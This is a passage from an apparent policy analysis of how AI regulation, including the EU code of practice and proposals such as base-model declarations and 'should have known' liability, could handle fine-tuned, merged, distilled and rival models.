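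The reference model must have completed a full assessment or have been on the market before the code was published. A model that nobody assessed under the code can therefore serve as the reference, provided there is no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The developer must also know enough about the reference model. Under the code, it is assumed to know enough about its own models and any others for which it has everything needed for a full assessment, including the weights.

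A developer whose model qualifies doesn't have to get independent evaluators to test it for that risk before release, or give outside researchers free access to it afterwards. This can save a lot of time, since under the code at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice*, such models are also exempt from the duty to publish summaries. The developer still has to identify the risks, run the benchmarks and justify the comparison in its report to the AI Office.

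This works very differently from an ancestry rule when applied to the seven models. The further-trained model descends directly from A but would probably score higher, so it would fail the benchmark condition. The rival has no connection with A but matches its scores, so it might qualify if its developer knew enough about A. Downloading A's weights may not be enough, because they don't come with A's training data or past test results. The makers of the small fine-tune and the merge normally aren't providers, so they have no duties to reduce.

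The drafters were right to prefer similarity to descent, because similarity is more closely tied to danger. The third condition is the weak point because it covers only differences the developer knows about, and fine-tuning can damage a model's safeguards without raising its benchmark scores. The code partly compensates by requiring a wide safety margin where information is missing.

A developer can still qualify for lighter duties when its model's ancestry is unknown, because it compares two existing models, its own and a reference model. But the developer of a merge with unknown parents can't rule out a flaw inherited from one of them, so it would need a wider margin. Developers also have to keep track of which reference model they used, which creates a record linking models by comparison rather than descent. If a reference model turns out to be unsafe, every developer that relied on it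 has six months to find another or complete the full assessment.

The code separately exempts models from its security requirements if they are less capable than at least one open-weight model. If the student were weaker than A, its developer wouldn't have to protect the student's weights from theft, since a thief could download something better. The rival's developer would still have to protect its weights because the rival is as capable as A.

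These rules were written for large companies. In a statement in *AI Act Documents*, the code's chairs said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have top-tier duties. A law that covered every descendant of a popular open model would need much simpler rules.

### Declaring the base model

A legislator could require anyone who releases a model to name its base model or state that they trained it from scratch. This would help a regulator apply any rule that depends on ancestry, and it would take an honest uploader a few minutes. An uploader who doesn't know the base model, such as the maker of a merged model, should be able to write "unknown" instead of having to guess.

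It is still hard to choose a default for models whose origin nobody declares, since covering them all and exempting them all both work badly. A size limit would be more practical. The law could require a capability test only for undeclared models above a certain number of parameters, which anyone with the weights can count. This would exempt most hobbyists' models, but nobody has shown what the number should be, and a small student distilled from A could fall below it.

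A declaration rule also has to make honesty cheaper than lying. If a covered base model brings duties that cost *D*, a false declaration has a probability *p* of being discovered, and the fine is *F*, then a developer who cares only about money will tell the truth when

*D* < *pF*

If the duties cost $50,000 and the regulator catches 2 per cent of false declarations, the fine has to exceed $2.5 million to deter them. Few small firms could pay that. If lighter duties cut the cost to $2,000, a fine above $100,000 would be enough. Reducing the duties on minor derivatives would therefore save money and make the record of their ancestry more reliable.

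Developers would have a reason to lie on the form if a blank entry led to an expensive test and a false one usually went unnoticed. Anonymous uploaders can ignore the fine, so the rule would work best on companies and on platforms that can refuse incomplete uploads.

### Descent the developer should have known about

The person who merged the two models might do everything right and still have a covered model, for example if both model cards falsely name a small, unregulated base. It would be unfair to fine someone for believing the cards.

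A law could therefore limit liability to descent that the developer knew about or should have discovered. Existing rules already make some allowance for ignorance, such as the Commission's fallback for secret compute figures. Levi and colleagues report a similar allowance for original developers in New York. When Governor Hochul approved the RAISE Act, she noted that large developers could describe the limits of what they knew about incidents involving models that unaffiliated third parties had modified.

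"Should have known" needs a definition, or developers will avoid checking a model's ancestry. A hobbyist might be expected to read the model cards and licences of both parent models. A company about to sell the merged model could also have to run a provenance test against the most widely used covered models. These tests are sometimes wrong, so a negative result should count as evidence of care even if it later proves false. Regulators would still have to prove what a developer knew, though, which could take months and would favour companies that keep few records.

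The bigger danger is that a maker's ignorance would exempt the model from coverage as well as the maker from blame. A dangerous merge is just as dangerous when its maker didn't know about A. A better rule would excuse the maker from past penalties but impose the duties once someone presents good evidence of descent. The EU uses similar timing when it designates a model below the compute threshold. The maker could then keep offering the merge only by taking on those duties, but copies that others had already downloaded would remain in use.

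### Different tests for different duties

A law can use different definitions of a covered model for different purposes. Arnold and Bernardo suggest that if a duty would produce redundant paperwork for similar models, the law could apply it to only one of them. Rules meant to prevent particular uses or risks may need to cover derivatives and distilled models, or the rules could become ineffective. Arnold and Bernardo also suggest lighter tiers for small companies, which might have to report some information without running the same evaluations as large ones.

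Model A's developer could publish one risk assessment covering the quantised copy, the small fine-tune and the merge. The firm that trained A further would need its own, because it had the money to change A substantially. A ban on supplying models whose safeguards against biological weapons have been removed could apply to any of them, however little compute the removal took. The rival model's developer would need its own assessment if the rules used a capability test or a lower compute threshold.

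The student is harder to classify. A's assessment may be of little use in judging it, because the student has different weights and may lack A's safeguards. Its developer could compare it with A to show that it is similarly safe, as the EU's code allows for top-tier models, or test it separately. Either would be much cheaper than a full assessment, but a regulator could require the comparison only if it knew that the student existed and had learned from A.
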